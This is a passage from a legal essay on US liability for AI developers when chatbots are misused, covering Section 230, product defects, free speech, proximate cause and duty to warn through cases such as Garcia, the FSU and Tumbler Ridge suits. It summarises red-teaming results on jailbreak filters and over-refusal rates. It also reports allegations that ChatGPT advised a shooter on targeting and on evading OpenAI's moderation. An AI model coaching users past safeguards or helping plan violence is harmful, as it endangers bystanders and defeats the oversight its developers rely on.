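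This resembles the problem that Prodigy faced, when moderating its bulletin boards made it liable for what users posted there. Henderson and colleagues would solve it with the part of Section 230 that protects the good-faith removal of objectionable material, whoever created it. They would read that part to mean that a developer's attempt to clean up its model's output never increases its liability. The families in Case A could not then argue that training the model to refuse some questions made the developer the author of the model's answers, but they could still sue over those answers.

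The worry seems overstated for general chatbots. Henderson and colleagues themselves think that even a model without safety training is unlikely to have Section 230 protection in most cases, because it also writes new text. A developer would therefore gain little protection by abandoning its safeguards. The incentive matters more for search summaries and advertising tools, where a company can realistically choose to quote rather than write new text.

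Platforms that use AI only to remove posts face less legal risk. Crowell & Moring cite *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), in which a federal court held that a site does not lose its protection by moderating with generative AI.

A less noticed part of the March ruling in *Bouck*, on the victims' claim that Meta knowingly assisted the fraud, may affect safeguards more. Meta's software had reviewed the advertisements before they ran, and Seeborg thought them so absurd that a jury could infer Meta knew they were fraudulent. Meta objected that no human had looked at them. Seeborg called this objection "confounding", because Meta had chosen to give the job to software. Tushnet objects that this penalises a company for automated review when it could have done no review at all, and Goldman thinks the judge passed too quickly over when a machine "knows" something.

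If other courts follow Seeborg, a developer whose software scans every conversation could "know" about many crimes. That would help the families in Case A, where the questions became alarming, more than the savers in Case B, where the swindlers' requests looked honest.

### A defence that no longer prevents a trial

Even a good Section 230 argument now protects a developer less, because the Ninth Circuit ruled in *California v. Meta* on 10 August 2026 that the statute gives no immunity from suit. The case combined thousands of suits accusing Meta and other companies of harming children with addictive platforms. Judge Nguyen wrote in the opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, that Congress knows how to grant immunity from suit when it wants to. For instance, one antitrust statute expressly spares certain defendants the "cost, burden, and risk of discovery and trial", and Section 230 contains nothing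 similar. The Tenth Circuit reached the same conclusion about Section 230 in 2016.

Judges can still dismiss weak suits at the start, as Seeborg did in *Suddeth*. But losing the immediate appeal matters for AI, because who wrote a false sentence is a question of fact. Plaintiffs who plausibly allege that a model wrote it can demand the prompts and outputs, and the developer may have to go through a whole trial before an appeals court considers its defence.

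### Claims about acts

Much misuse causes harm without anyone publishing anything, and in those cases it may not matter who authored the output. Nguyen's opinion repeats the Ninth Circuit's rule that courts must consider each claim separately and ask what duty it would impose on the company. Section 230 bars the claim if that duty would require the company to monitor other people's content.

The families in Case A have two complaints, and the rule applies differently to each. One is that the chatbot gave a murderer useful answers, which the developer's own model wrote. The other is that the developer did nothing about the murderer's messages, which were his own content. The developer can argue that a duty to read its users' messages is a duty to monitor. This argument is probably its best use of Section 230 in the case.

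The families could reply with *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016). Two men had used a networking site for the modeling industry to find women, lure them to fake auditions and rape them. A victim alleged that the site's owner knew about the men and failed to warn its users. The Ninth Circuit let the claim proceed because the owner could have warned users without checking or removing anything they posted. If the developer's employees had read the gunman's conversation, the families' claim would look much like this one. If nobody had read it, and the families say that somebody should have, the developer's argument is stronger. Even then, the developer had not published the gunman's messages to anyone, so it is hard to argue that the families are treating the developer as their publisher.

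In Case C, the criminals used the model to break into computers. The code did its damage by running, whether or not anyone read it. Henderson and colleagues leave such cases out of their analysis because they concern conduct more than speech. The Ninth Circuit has begun to deal with them under the federal hacking statute. In a ruling that Techdirt covered in August 2026, the court held that a person, not an AI agent, "accesses" a computer. Working out which person can be difficult, but it is easy in Case C because the criminals directed the attack.

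The dead patient's family would complain that the developer had released a model whose safeguards anyone could remove. Section 230 offers the developer little help, because it supplied the model. A website that only hosted the model for download would have a much better defence, since somebody else had provided the file. The developer would have to argue instead that a model is not a product, or that removable safeguards do not make it defective.

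## Is a model a product, and is a weak safeguard a defect?

European Union law treats software as a product. American judges are still deciding whether it is one, and they disagree. The answer matters less because a victim can still sue a developer for negligence if its model is not a product. But a product claim may succeed without proof of carelessness. The dead patient's family in Case C would want that option, since the model's publisher may have followed every custom of its industry.

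### The mushroom guide

Courts have long kept ideas and expression outside product liability. In the leading case, two people picked and ate wild mushrooms after checking them in *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, and both needed liver transplants. They sued Putnam, which had bought the finished books from a British publisher and sold them in America. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, Sneed (1991) ruled for Putnam. He reasoned that a book's paper and print may be a product, but the ideas in it are not. He feared that strict liability for words would frighten authors into silence. He also rejected the negligence claim, because a publisher has no duty to check the facts in its books.

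In their best argument, the readers compared the guide to aeronautical charts, which several courts had treated as products, so a pilot's family could sue the maker of a chart that left out a mountain. Sneed answered that a chart is a technical tool, like a compass, while the guide was more like a book on how to use a compass. He suggested that software that fails to produce the result its makers designed it for might also count as a product.

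A chatbot can fall on either side of this line. The man in Case A who asks how fast the police usually arrive uses the answer much as a pilot uses a chart, while a student who asks for an essay on the causes of mass shootings is using something closer to a book. Sneed's reasons also fit a developer less well than they fitted Putnam, which had neither written nor edited the guide. A developer can train its model not to give certain answers, which weakens Sneed's point that ideas have "wings we cannot clip".

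### Suing over a feature

Plaintiffs have avoided *Winter* by suing over how software works instead of the words and pictures it carries. In 2017, three young men died in Wisconsin when their car, which had reached 123 miles an hour, left the road and hit a tree. One of them had just opened Snapchat's Speed Filter, which let users put their speed on a photo. Many users believed that the app would reward them for going over 100. The parents of two of the men sued for negligent design.

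In *Lemmon v. Snap* (Wardlaw, 2021), the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not bar a negligent-design claim against Snap. The court reasoned that Snap, as a manufacturer, had a duty to design a reasonably safe product and could have met that duty without altering anything its users posted. The court also quoted a Wisconsin decision under which manufacturers must "foresee all reasonable uses and misuses" of what they make.

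The court did not find Snapchat defective, and it left open whether the filter had caused the crash. In *The Ninth Circuit's Confusing Ruling Over Snapchat's Speed Filter*, Goldman (2021) thinks that Section 230 probably still applies whenever an alleged design defect produces other people's content, which would cover most lawsuits against platforms. That protection would not help an AI developer much, because the developer's model usually writes the content itself.

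A Georgia case about the same filter is a closer match to misuse, because the injured man was not using the app. A driver who was allegedly trying to record a speed above 100 miles an hour hit Wentworth Maynard's car and permanently injured him. A lower court held that Snap had no duty to design against a third party's intentional misuse. In *Maynard v. Snapchat* (2022), Georgia's Supreme Court reversed, holding that a manufacturer must take reasonable care over risks it can reasonably foresee, and that intentional misuse does not automatically remove that duty. The families in Case A would rely heavily on that ruling. The developer would answer that a gunman, unlike a reckless driver, intends to hurt people.

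### What the judge decided in *Garcia*

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother's suit over her teenager's suicide, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused on 21 May 2025 to dismiss most of the claims, taking the mother's allegations as true. That ruling is narrower than the idea that a chatbot is a product, for which people cite the case more often than any other.

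Conway accepted that courts generally do not treat ideas, words or expressions as products. She therefore separated the allegations about content, such as the characters' sexual conversations with the boy and their remarks about suicide, from those about design. The design allegations were that the company did not check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and programmed its characters with human mannerisms such as stuttering. She held that the app was a product "so far as" the claims arose from defects in the app and not from ideas or expressions within it.

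The parties settled in January 2026, so no jury considered whether those features were defects and no appeals court reviewed the distinction. Conway's order doesn't bind other judges, though they can follow it if they find it persuasive.

Her reasoning has a weakness that matters for misuse. She wrote that the harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects", but a plaintiff could say that about almost any bad answer, because a better filter would have stopped it. The mushroom readers could have said that the lack of a fact-checker was a design defect in Putnam's book. They did argue that Putnam should have printed a warning, but Sneed refused to bring back a duty he had just rejected "by renaming it a 'mere' warning label".

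At least one court has rejected product claims over safeguards. In *Bogard v. TikTok*, parents complained that the tools for reporting dangerous videos on TikTok and YouTube did not work properly, so the videos stayed up. Magistrate Judge Virginia DeMarchi dismissed their product claims in February 2025. The law firm Dechert reads her decision as placing content moderation outside product liability altogether. If a court treated a developer's filters the same way, the families in Case A would lose their product claim at the start. They could reply that TikTok was moderating other people's videos, while a developer's filter is part of what it sells.

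Conway's distinction works for some safeguards. Closing an account or limiting how many people can use a dangerous capability doesn't depend on the ideas in any particular answer. But training a model to refuse a topic restricts which ideas it will express, so a claim that the model should have refused is harder to separate from a claim about content.

### The verdict against Meta and YouTube

The largest test of design claims so far was a social media case, which the plaintiff won without a product claim. In the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl ruled that Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube were not products, but she let the young plaintiffs sue for negligence over features they said had addicted them. She wrote that applying product law to social media would be like fitting "a four-dimensional peg into a three-dimensional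 hole". SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, which quotes the line, argues that she was wrong, because companies mass-produce these features and every user gets the same ones.

In March 2026, a jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube had been a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman who had used their platforms since childhood. It awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). Meta asked Judge Kuhl to throw out the verdict under Section 230, arguing that other people's content, not the platforms themselves, had addicted the woman, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. Kuhl refused in June. Meta appealed in July, and YouTube said it would too.

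The highest court in Massachusetts took a similar view of Section 230 on 10 April. It allowed the state to sue Meta over Instagram features that allegedly exploit young people, because the claims concerned Meta's own design, not anyone's posts. Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta From Claims* (2026) notes that many courts elsewhere disagree. The court did not need to decide whether Instagram was a product, because the state had sued for unfair and deceptive business practices and for public nuisance.

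Both cases are about harm to users, but the idea that a company answers for its own design choices, even when other people's content played a part, carries over to misuse. Courts have done less to test the harder question of whether a company also answers for harm to a stranger whom the user attacks. In *Neville v. Snap*, families alleged that Snapchat's design had helped drug dealers sell fentanyl to minors, who died. The dealers were misusing the app to commit crimes, so the case is closer to AI misuse than the addiction suits are. SCOCAblog reports that the judge called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy" and let the product claims go forward. Kuhl was more cautious in the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2024), where she struck out some of the plaintiffs' allegations about misconduct by third parties but left others in place.

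### The ChatGPT suits in San Francisco

The main group of product suits against OpenAI is in San Francisco. At the end of January 2026, a judge ordered 13 cases to be coordinated, so one judge handles their common questions. The cases include the suit by the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who took his own life, and one over Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026).

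The plaintiffs mostly allege that ChatGPT endorsed users' suicidal thoughts or reinforced their delusions, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026)). In December, the families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible (KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*). No court appears to have ruled on the company's main defences yet.

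Two of these cases bear on misuse. OpenAI has responded to the Raines partly by arguing that their son misused ChatGPT, in violation of its terms of use. If the court decides that a manufacturer must guard against such misuse when it is foreseeable, plaintiffs in cases like Case A will cite the decision. Soelberg's mother, unlike the other victims, was a bystander. Her family's complaint still differs from one about a clear-headed user who planned to do harm, because her family says that ChatGPT fed the delusions that led to her death.

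Being a bystander should not in itself prevent a victim from suing. Florida's Supreme Court extended strict liability to foreseeable bystanders in 1976, in a case that Conway cites, and other states have done the same. Someone hit by a car because its brakes failed can sue the manufacturer without having bought the car.

### Two tests for a defective design

If a court treats the model as a product, the victim must then show that its design was defective. American courts have two main tests for this, and SCOCAblog describes California's versions. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-benefit test, which many states call risk-utility, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, given the feasibility and cost of a safer alternative.

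The consumer expectations test suits an exploding bottle, because everyone knows that bottles should not explode. It is harder to apply to misuse, since a user like the gunman in Case A gets roughly what he expected. The families could argue that ordinary people expect a chatbot not to help plan a massacre, particularly if its developer has advertised its refusals, and many jurors would agree. But ordinary people have little idea how often a good filter fails. California's Supreme Court held in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) that juries should not use this test when they cannot judge from everyday experience how safely a design should perform. That probably rules out the test for a claim about a long conversation in which each question was innocent on its own.

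That leaves the risk-utility test. Most states applying it require the victim to identify a reasonable alternative design, but in California, once the victim shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks (*Barker v. Lull Engineering*, 1978). Even there, a plaintiff who cannot say what the company should have built instead will struggle to win.

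### What the filters cost

The families in Case A would have to name a safeguard and give evidence of its effect on misuse, what it costs to run and how often it makes the model refuse legitimate requests. Developers have published such figures for one kind of safeguard, filters that check conversations for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons.

Early in 2025, Sharma, Tong, Mu and colleagues at Anthropic described an influential version in *Constitutional Classifiers*. The filters cut the success rate of a set of machine-written attempts to get dangerous answers from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the refusal rate for ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. When Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version, four of the 339 participants got through all eight levels.

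Filters have since come to need much less computing power. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026), also from Anthropic, describes a system that runs a lightweight check on every exchange and a more intensive one only on those that look suspicious. The system used a fortieth of the computing power of the paper's baseline filter and refused 0.05% of ordinary requests. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking it, and it gave strong protection against methods that would work on every kind of dangerous question.

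These figures are good evidence that a model without such a filter is now defectively designed, at least if it can give serious help with weapons. They do not show that a model from 2024 was defective, because courts usually ask what was feasible when the manufacturer sold the product. Even a rate of 0.05% can also mean many refusals. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) puts ChatGPT's traffic at more than 20 billion messages a week. At that rate, the filter would refuse more than 10 million of them, nearly all from people with no bad intentions.

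The families in Case A cannot rely directly on these results. Hardly anyone has an innocent reason to ask for detailed instructions on making a nerve agent, but nearly everyone who asks when a shopping centre is busiest wants to avoid the queues. A filter that checks one answer at a time would either miss the man's plan or refuse many shoppers. The families would do better to propose a monitor that checks whole conversations and sends the alarming ones to an employee.

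Let *k* be the number of shootings such a monitor would prevent in a year, *H* the harm from each, *C* its running cost, *r* the number of honest users it wrongly interrupts and *w* what each of them loses. The monitor is worth having if

*kH* > *C* + *rw*

Suppose the monitor costs $30 million a year and wrongly interrupts 200,000 people, who each lose $50 worth of time and privacy. The total cost is $40 million. If the monitor prevents one shooting a year that would have killed four people, and we value each life at $13 million, close to the figure the US Department of Transportation has used for road safety, the benefit is $52 million. Because the benefit exceeds the cost, the design without the monitor fails the test.

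But suppose half of these gunmen would have gone ahead anyway, using a search engine or a rival chatbot. The expected benefit then drops to $26 million, and the developer wins. The answer depends mostly on *k*, which nobody has published. Developers know how many conversations their systems flag and how many of those turn out to be serious, so the families would need the developers' internal records. The families could also point out that the same monitor would catch stalkers and kidnappers. A jury that counted only the benefit of preventing shootings would undervalue the monitor.

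Some safeguards are so cheap that this arithmetic is unnecessary. In April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass and humiliate her. Judge Harold Kahn ordered the company to keep his account suspended until a further hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). Keeping one account closed costs almost nothing and inconveniences one person. The order was temporary and did not find ChatGPT defective. It suggests that a victim's position is much better once the developer knows which user is dangerous, though her natural claim is then negligence rather than bad design.

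A developer's past efforts also matter more under negligence than under strict liability, where they would not count in its favor. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the judge treated the company's extensive work on reducing false answers as evidence that it had not been negligent, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026).

### Swindlers and downloaded models

Product liability would probably not help the savers in Case B. With some exceptions, American courts use it to compensate physical injury and property damage, and leave purely financial losses to contract and fraud law. The savers would also have trouble naming a better design for the model. A filter that blocked investment advertisements would also hurt honest fund managers, and the deployer was better placed than the developer to check the fund.

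In Case C, the patient's family would have more trouble showing that the model was defective than that it was a product, which reverses the usual difficulty. An open-weight model looks more like an ordinary product than a hosted chatbot does, since the publisher releases identical copies and has no further dealings with most of the people who download one. The publisher of a free model might still dispute that it is a product, because the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law, requires a product to be "distributed commercially".

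Plaintiffs could argue that the publisher should have left dangerous knowledge out of the training data, or built in safeguards that survive further training. They would need an expert to show that either would have worked without ruining the model for other users. That is particularly hard for hacking, because the skills needed to break into a hospital's computers also help its staff secure them. If no such design existed, the only alternative would have been to keep the parameters private. A court may well regard that as a different product, and courts are reluctant to call a whole category of product defective.

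### Free speech

Developers also have a First Amendment defence, which applies whether or not the model is a product. They argue that awarding damages for a chatbot's answer punishes speech that users have a right to receive.

This argument got further in *Garcia* than most accounts of the case suggest. Conway held that Character Technologies could rely on its users' rights, much as the Supreme Court once let a beer vendor challenge a law that discriminated against young male customers. But the company also had to show that its chatbot's output was speech, and she was "not prepared" to accept that "at this stage". She drew on *Moody v. NetChoice*, where Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked in a separate opinion whether a platform that leaves decisions to an AI tool is still making an expressive choice of its own.

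FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) urged Conway to let an appeals court decide the question immediately. The free-speech group argued that uncertainty about the First Amendment would discourage lawful expression in the meantime, and that early rulings on a new technology can shape the law for a long time. The settlement left her provisional answer in place.

Critics of the defence can support Conway's doubts with a test that the legal scholars Austin and Levy call "speech certainty". Hilbert explains that, under this test, words are someone's speech only if that person knows what they are at the time. Engineers do not know which words their model will produce, so the words would not be the developer's speech.

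This argument goes too far, because it would let a state forbid chatbots to criticise its governor without raising any First Amendment question. It also leaves out readers' interest in an answer about vaccines or tax law, which is the same whether or not an engineer foresaw the wording. Courts will probably give much chatbot output some protection.

Victims of misuse can still have a case despite the First Amendment. Speech that helps a particular person commit a crime has never had full protection, and a court allowed a lawsuit against the publisher of *Hit Man* to proceed. More importantly, many safeguards do not restrict ideas. If the families in Case A argue that the model should never tell anyone when shopping centres are crowded, they are asking a court to suppress lawful information, and the First Amendment defence is strong. A sensible plaintiff will instead argue that the developer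 should have noticed an alarming conversation and closed the account, which asks the court to regulate how the company dealt with a customer. The developer could still respond that monitoring can discourage people from asking sensitive questions, but that constitutional argument would be weaker.

### Suing over safety claims

State governments have avoided most of these difficulties by focusing on what OpenAI said about safety. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued the company, mainly alleging that it made unfounded claims about how safe its products were (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Their examples of harm include helping with violence, encouraging delusions and giving dangerous medical advice. Iowa added a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous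 agents. Florida had sued over similar concerns in June, and Texas has also sued under its consumer protection laws, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

These suits do not depend on whether courts treat OpenAI as a manufacturer or a platform. If a locksmith advertises a lock as impossible to pick and a child can open it with a hairpin, a state can sue over the advertisement without proving that the lock had a design defect. OpenAI's statements about safety are plainly its own content, so Section 230 should not protect them, and the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising. The states also allege that some of ChatGPT's safeguards are easy to get around. They can use this as evidence that the company's promises were false, and they do not have to describe a better safeguard or estimate its cost.

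The families in Case A would gain less from this approach. They never relied on anything OpenAI or any other developer said about safety, and fines go to the state unless a court orders payments to victims. A developer could also avoid such suits by promising less, without changing its safeguards.

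## When another person's act stands between the model and the harm

A victim who proves that a developer was careless, or that its safeguard was defective, must still connect that failure to harm that someone else caused on purpose. In Case A, the developer will argue that the gunman, not the developer, killed those people. American courts consider this argument at two points. A judge decides whether the developer owed the victims a duty of care. If it did, a jury usually decides proximate cause, meaning whether the killings were closely enough connected to the developer's failure.

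### Crimes that break the chain

Courts once held that almost any deliberate crime ended everyone else's responsibility for the harm. In Kentucky, a railway's tank car derailed and spilled gasoline into the street, Charles Duerr struck a match, and the explosion injured someone living nearby. Duerr said he was lighting a cigar, but some evidence suggested he meant to start a fire. In *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge & Railroad Co.* (1910), the state's highest court held that the railway could be liable if Duerr had been careless but not if he had acted maliciously, because a railway should expect people to light cigars but need not expect arson.

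An exception to this rule matters more for misuse of AI than the rule itself. Another person's crime does not excuse a careless defendant if the risk of that crime was what made the defendant's conduct careless. In *Hines v. Garrett* (1921), a train carried a young woman past her station, and the conductor told her to walk back through a hollow where tramps were known to gather. Two men raped her on the way. Virginia's highest court held that their crimes need not excuse the railway, because the danger of such an attack was what made it careless to send her there.

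A weapons filter exists only to stop people who want weapons. If a user's crime always excused the developer, no court could hold the developer liable for a weak filter, however careless it had been. The exception therefore applies to most complaints about safeguards, but only when the crime is the kind the safeguard should have prevented. If a developer never tests its filter for biological weapons and a burglar uses the model to plan a break-in, the missing test does not make the developer liable for the burglary.

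Victims must also show that better conduct would probably have prevented the harm, which can be a harsh standard. If a police visit would have stopped three in ten of the gunmen whom developers failed to report, each family could show only a 30% chance that a report would have saved their relative, when the law requires more than 50%. Every family would lose and developers would pay nothing, even though reporting would have prevented almost a third of the shootings.

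Even a family that wins may collect only part of its loss. A defendant in California pays only its own share of damages for pain and grief, and the jury can assign a share to the criminal. In *Weidenfeller v. Star and Garter* (1991), a jury put 75% of the fault for an assault outside a bar on the attacker and 20% on the bar, and an appeals court upheld the split. Florida's Supreme Court, by contrast, refused to let careless businesses reduce their share by assigning fault to the gunman in *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), a case about a man shot in a Wal-Mart parking lot. The two main groups of shooting suits against OpenAI are in these two states.

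### The Florida State suits

A gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University in April 2025. Prosecutors say ChatGPT advised the accused on where and when he would find the most victims, which gun and ammunition to use, and whether the gun would be useful at short range (Fortune, 2026). Authorities also say it told him that an attack draws more media attention if children are involved (Martin, Associated Press). No civil court has yet found these allegations true, and OpenAI denies wrongdoing.

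Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba was one of the two people killed, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026. Her complaint says the company "should have realized" that the man's questions, taken together, would lead to mass casualties (LegalReader, *Family of FSU Shooting Victim Files Lawsuit Against OpenAI, ChatGPT*, 2026). Reese Gourley, a survivor, sued OpenAI in August (Cross, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*, 2026).

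OpenAI argued in its September motion to dismiss that it could not have known the plan. That does not fully answer Joshi's complaint, because negligence law also covers what a reasonable company would have noticed. OpenAI's better argument is that a reasonable company would not have noticed either, because a question about ammunition is ordinary in a country with so many hunters. Joshi's reply rests on the word "combination", since the more of the questions a court considers together, the harder it is to call them ordinary.

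In October OpenAI asked the court to dismiss three suits over the shooting, arguing that it is not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The argument about factual information is strong for any single fact a library could have supplied, but weaker if the chatbot selected facts to suit a plan. Joshi answered the same month that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). The court does not appear to have ruled on the motions.

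Two older Florida decisions should help the plaintiffs. In *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992), the state's Supreme Court held that anyone whose conduct creates a foreseeable zone of risk owes a duty to the people in it. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), the court let a woman sue a shop that had sold a rifle to a drunk man, who then shot her. But a shop assistant could see that the man was drunk. If nobody at OpenAI read the conversations, the plaintiffs must persuade the court that the company should have had staff or software to flag them.

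Florida's own suit avoids some of these difficulties. Attorney General James Uthmeier filed it on 1 June, after opening an investigation that he later widened to possible criminal charges (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). The suit relies on consumer protection law, and a federal judge sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). That ruling decided only which court would hear the case, not who was to blame for the shooting.

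Later that month Uthmeier asked for an order barring OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. Such an order is meant to prevent future harm, so the state need not trace a particular death to a particular answer, as a widow suing over a death must. Clay Calvert of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, thinks the suit probably offers other plaintiffs a playbook whether or not it succeeds (Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*).

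### What OpenAI knew about the Tumbler Ridge shooter

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two relatives at home and six people at a school, and then killed herself. This case has more evidence of what OpenAI knew beforehand. The company admits that it banned her ChatGPT account because her use was so concerning, and she got round the ban by opening a second account, according to Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*. OpenAI banned her in June 2025, eight months before the attack, after she described scenes of gun violence. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that staff discussed calling the police and decided against it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote in a local newspaper that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted them.

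The plaintiffs also allege, and OpenAI denies, that executives overruled staff who wanted to call the police. *Mother Jones* has reported that ChatGPT advised the shooter on evading OpenAI's moderation and, as IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026) relays, told her how to make a 3D-printed gun. No court has decided whether any of this happened.

OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the conversations selectively. It says that ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. By its account, she disliked the newer, more cautious version, said she would use another company's model, and then cut her use of ChatGPT by more than 90%. If that is right, the plaintiffs will find it harder to show that the harm would not have happened without ChatGPT's help. The refusals suggest that OpenAI's safeguards often worked, but they also hurt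 its defence because they suggest that its systems had recognised hundreds of troubling requests from one person.

*B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) reports that plaintiffs had filed 38 Tumbler Ridge cases in the federal court in San Francisco by late September. Seven came from families in April and thirty more in early September, after mediation failed. *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that the province's premier blames OpenAI for walking away from those talks. The province and the local school board filed the last of the 38 to recover public money, including the cost of emergency services and a new school. Sharma points out that the complaint repeatedly calls these costs "extraordinary". That may be because governments often cannot recover the ordinary cost of sending police and ambulances.

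OpenAI first argued that the cases belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are. The choice of country could greatly affect damages, because Canadian courts cap awards for pain and suffering, while California has no cap in cases like these. Some weeks before December, the company also moved to dismiss the cases, arguing that it had no duty to warn the police. An unredacted version of the motion became public on 7 December.

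In the main ruling so far, on 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused OpenAI's request to keep all the quoted conversations sealed, though she allowed narrow redactions of material such as instructions for making weapons. OpenAI had relied partly on the Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy law. Corley held that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). Even where the Act does apply, it lets a company disclose messages when it believes in good faith that someone's life is in danger, so the Act would have been a poor reason for not calling the police.

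### Whether anyone had to warn the police

American law usually doesn't require people to protect a stranger from a third person. A man who overhears a murder plot in a café and does nothing behaves badly, but the victim's family normally cannot sue him. Courts make an exception when the defendant has a special relationship with the victim or the criminal.

The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs rely on the best-known such case, *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A student told his therapist at a University of California hospital that he intended to kill a woman, whom the therapist could easily have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. The campus police briefly detained him, but nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her. California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who recognises, or should recognise, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care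 to protect that person.

OpenAI replies that it is not a therapist and has no such "special duty". The California precedents give this argument some support. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a boy in custody had said that he would kill a young child in his neighbourhood if he was released, but not which child. The county released him without alerting the police or local parents, and within a day he killed a five-year-old. The court held that the county had no duty to warn because he had not threatened anyone in particular. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs will have a stronger case if the conversations named the school, or at least pointed to it.

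The plaintiffs' case is stronger than the comparison with therapists suggests, because OpenAI staff had the Tumbler Ridge shooter's own written words, whereas a therapist hears what a patient chooses to reveal in an hour a week. The staff thought those words serious enough to close her account, and they had time to discuss what to do. A duty limited to conversations that employees have read and judged dangerous would not make OpenAI guess about hundreds of millions of other users, but it would again give companies a reason not to read alerts.

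Plaintiffs do not need to show a special relationship if the defendant created the danger. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a radio station offered money to the first listener to reach a disc jockey who was driving around Los Angeles. Two teenagers racing to find him forced a car off the road, and its driver died. The station was liable, even without a special relationship, because its broadcast had encouraged the race. If ChatGPT did coach the shooter in avoiding moderation, a claim based on that coaching would resemble *Weirum* more than *Tarasoff*, and the lack of a duty to warn would not be a defense.

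British Columbia also claims negligent entrustment, because OpenAI went on supplying ChatGPT to someone it had banned for violent misuse. This claim works only if the company knew, or should have known, that the second account was hers. Similarly, a gun shop that has turned a customer away is not negligent if he comes back in a convincing disguise and buys a gun, but it is if he comes back undisguised and gives the same address. Evidence about whether OpenAI could have linked the two accounts using its systems is therefore likely to be important.

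In Case A, the developer's employees may not have read any of the gunman's messages. If they had, his questions about one shopping centre would have made the victims easier to identify than the child in *Thompson*, but harder to identify than Tarasoff. The families would probably do better to base their first claim on the chatbot's answers and add the failure to warn as a second.

### Customers who use a product for crime

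The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs also accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting a mass shooting. This is their most serious accusation, but it is probably their weakest claim because the Supreme Court has rejected three attempts in recent years to hold suppliers liable for what their customers did.

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed by an Islamic State gunman in an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. They argued that the companies had aided the group by hosting its accounts and recommending its posts through their algorithms. Although the companies knew in general that the group used their services, the Supreme Court ruled for them unanimously, because aiding means consciously taking part in a wrong and helping to make it succeed. The companies had treated the group like any of their billion other users, and the plaintiffs had not connected their services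 closely enough to the nightclub attack. The Court also saw no established duty to cut off customers who turn out to be using a service for crime.

Mexico made a similar argument about guns in *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025). It alleged that American manufacturers supplied dealers they knew were selling to traffickers. The 2005 firearms statute would have let Mexico sue if the manufacturers had aided illegal sales, but the Court again found that knowledge and indifference were not enough. Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales the companies had aided. Justice Elena Kagan contrasted the case with *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), where a drug company had sold a country doctor far more morphine than his patients could have needed and had encouraged his orders with discounts.

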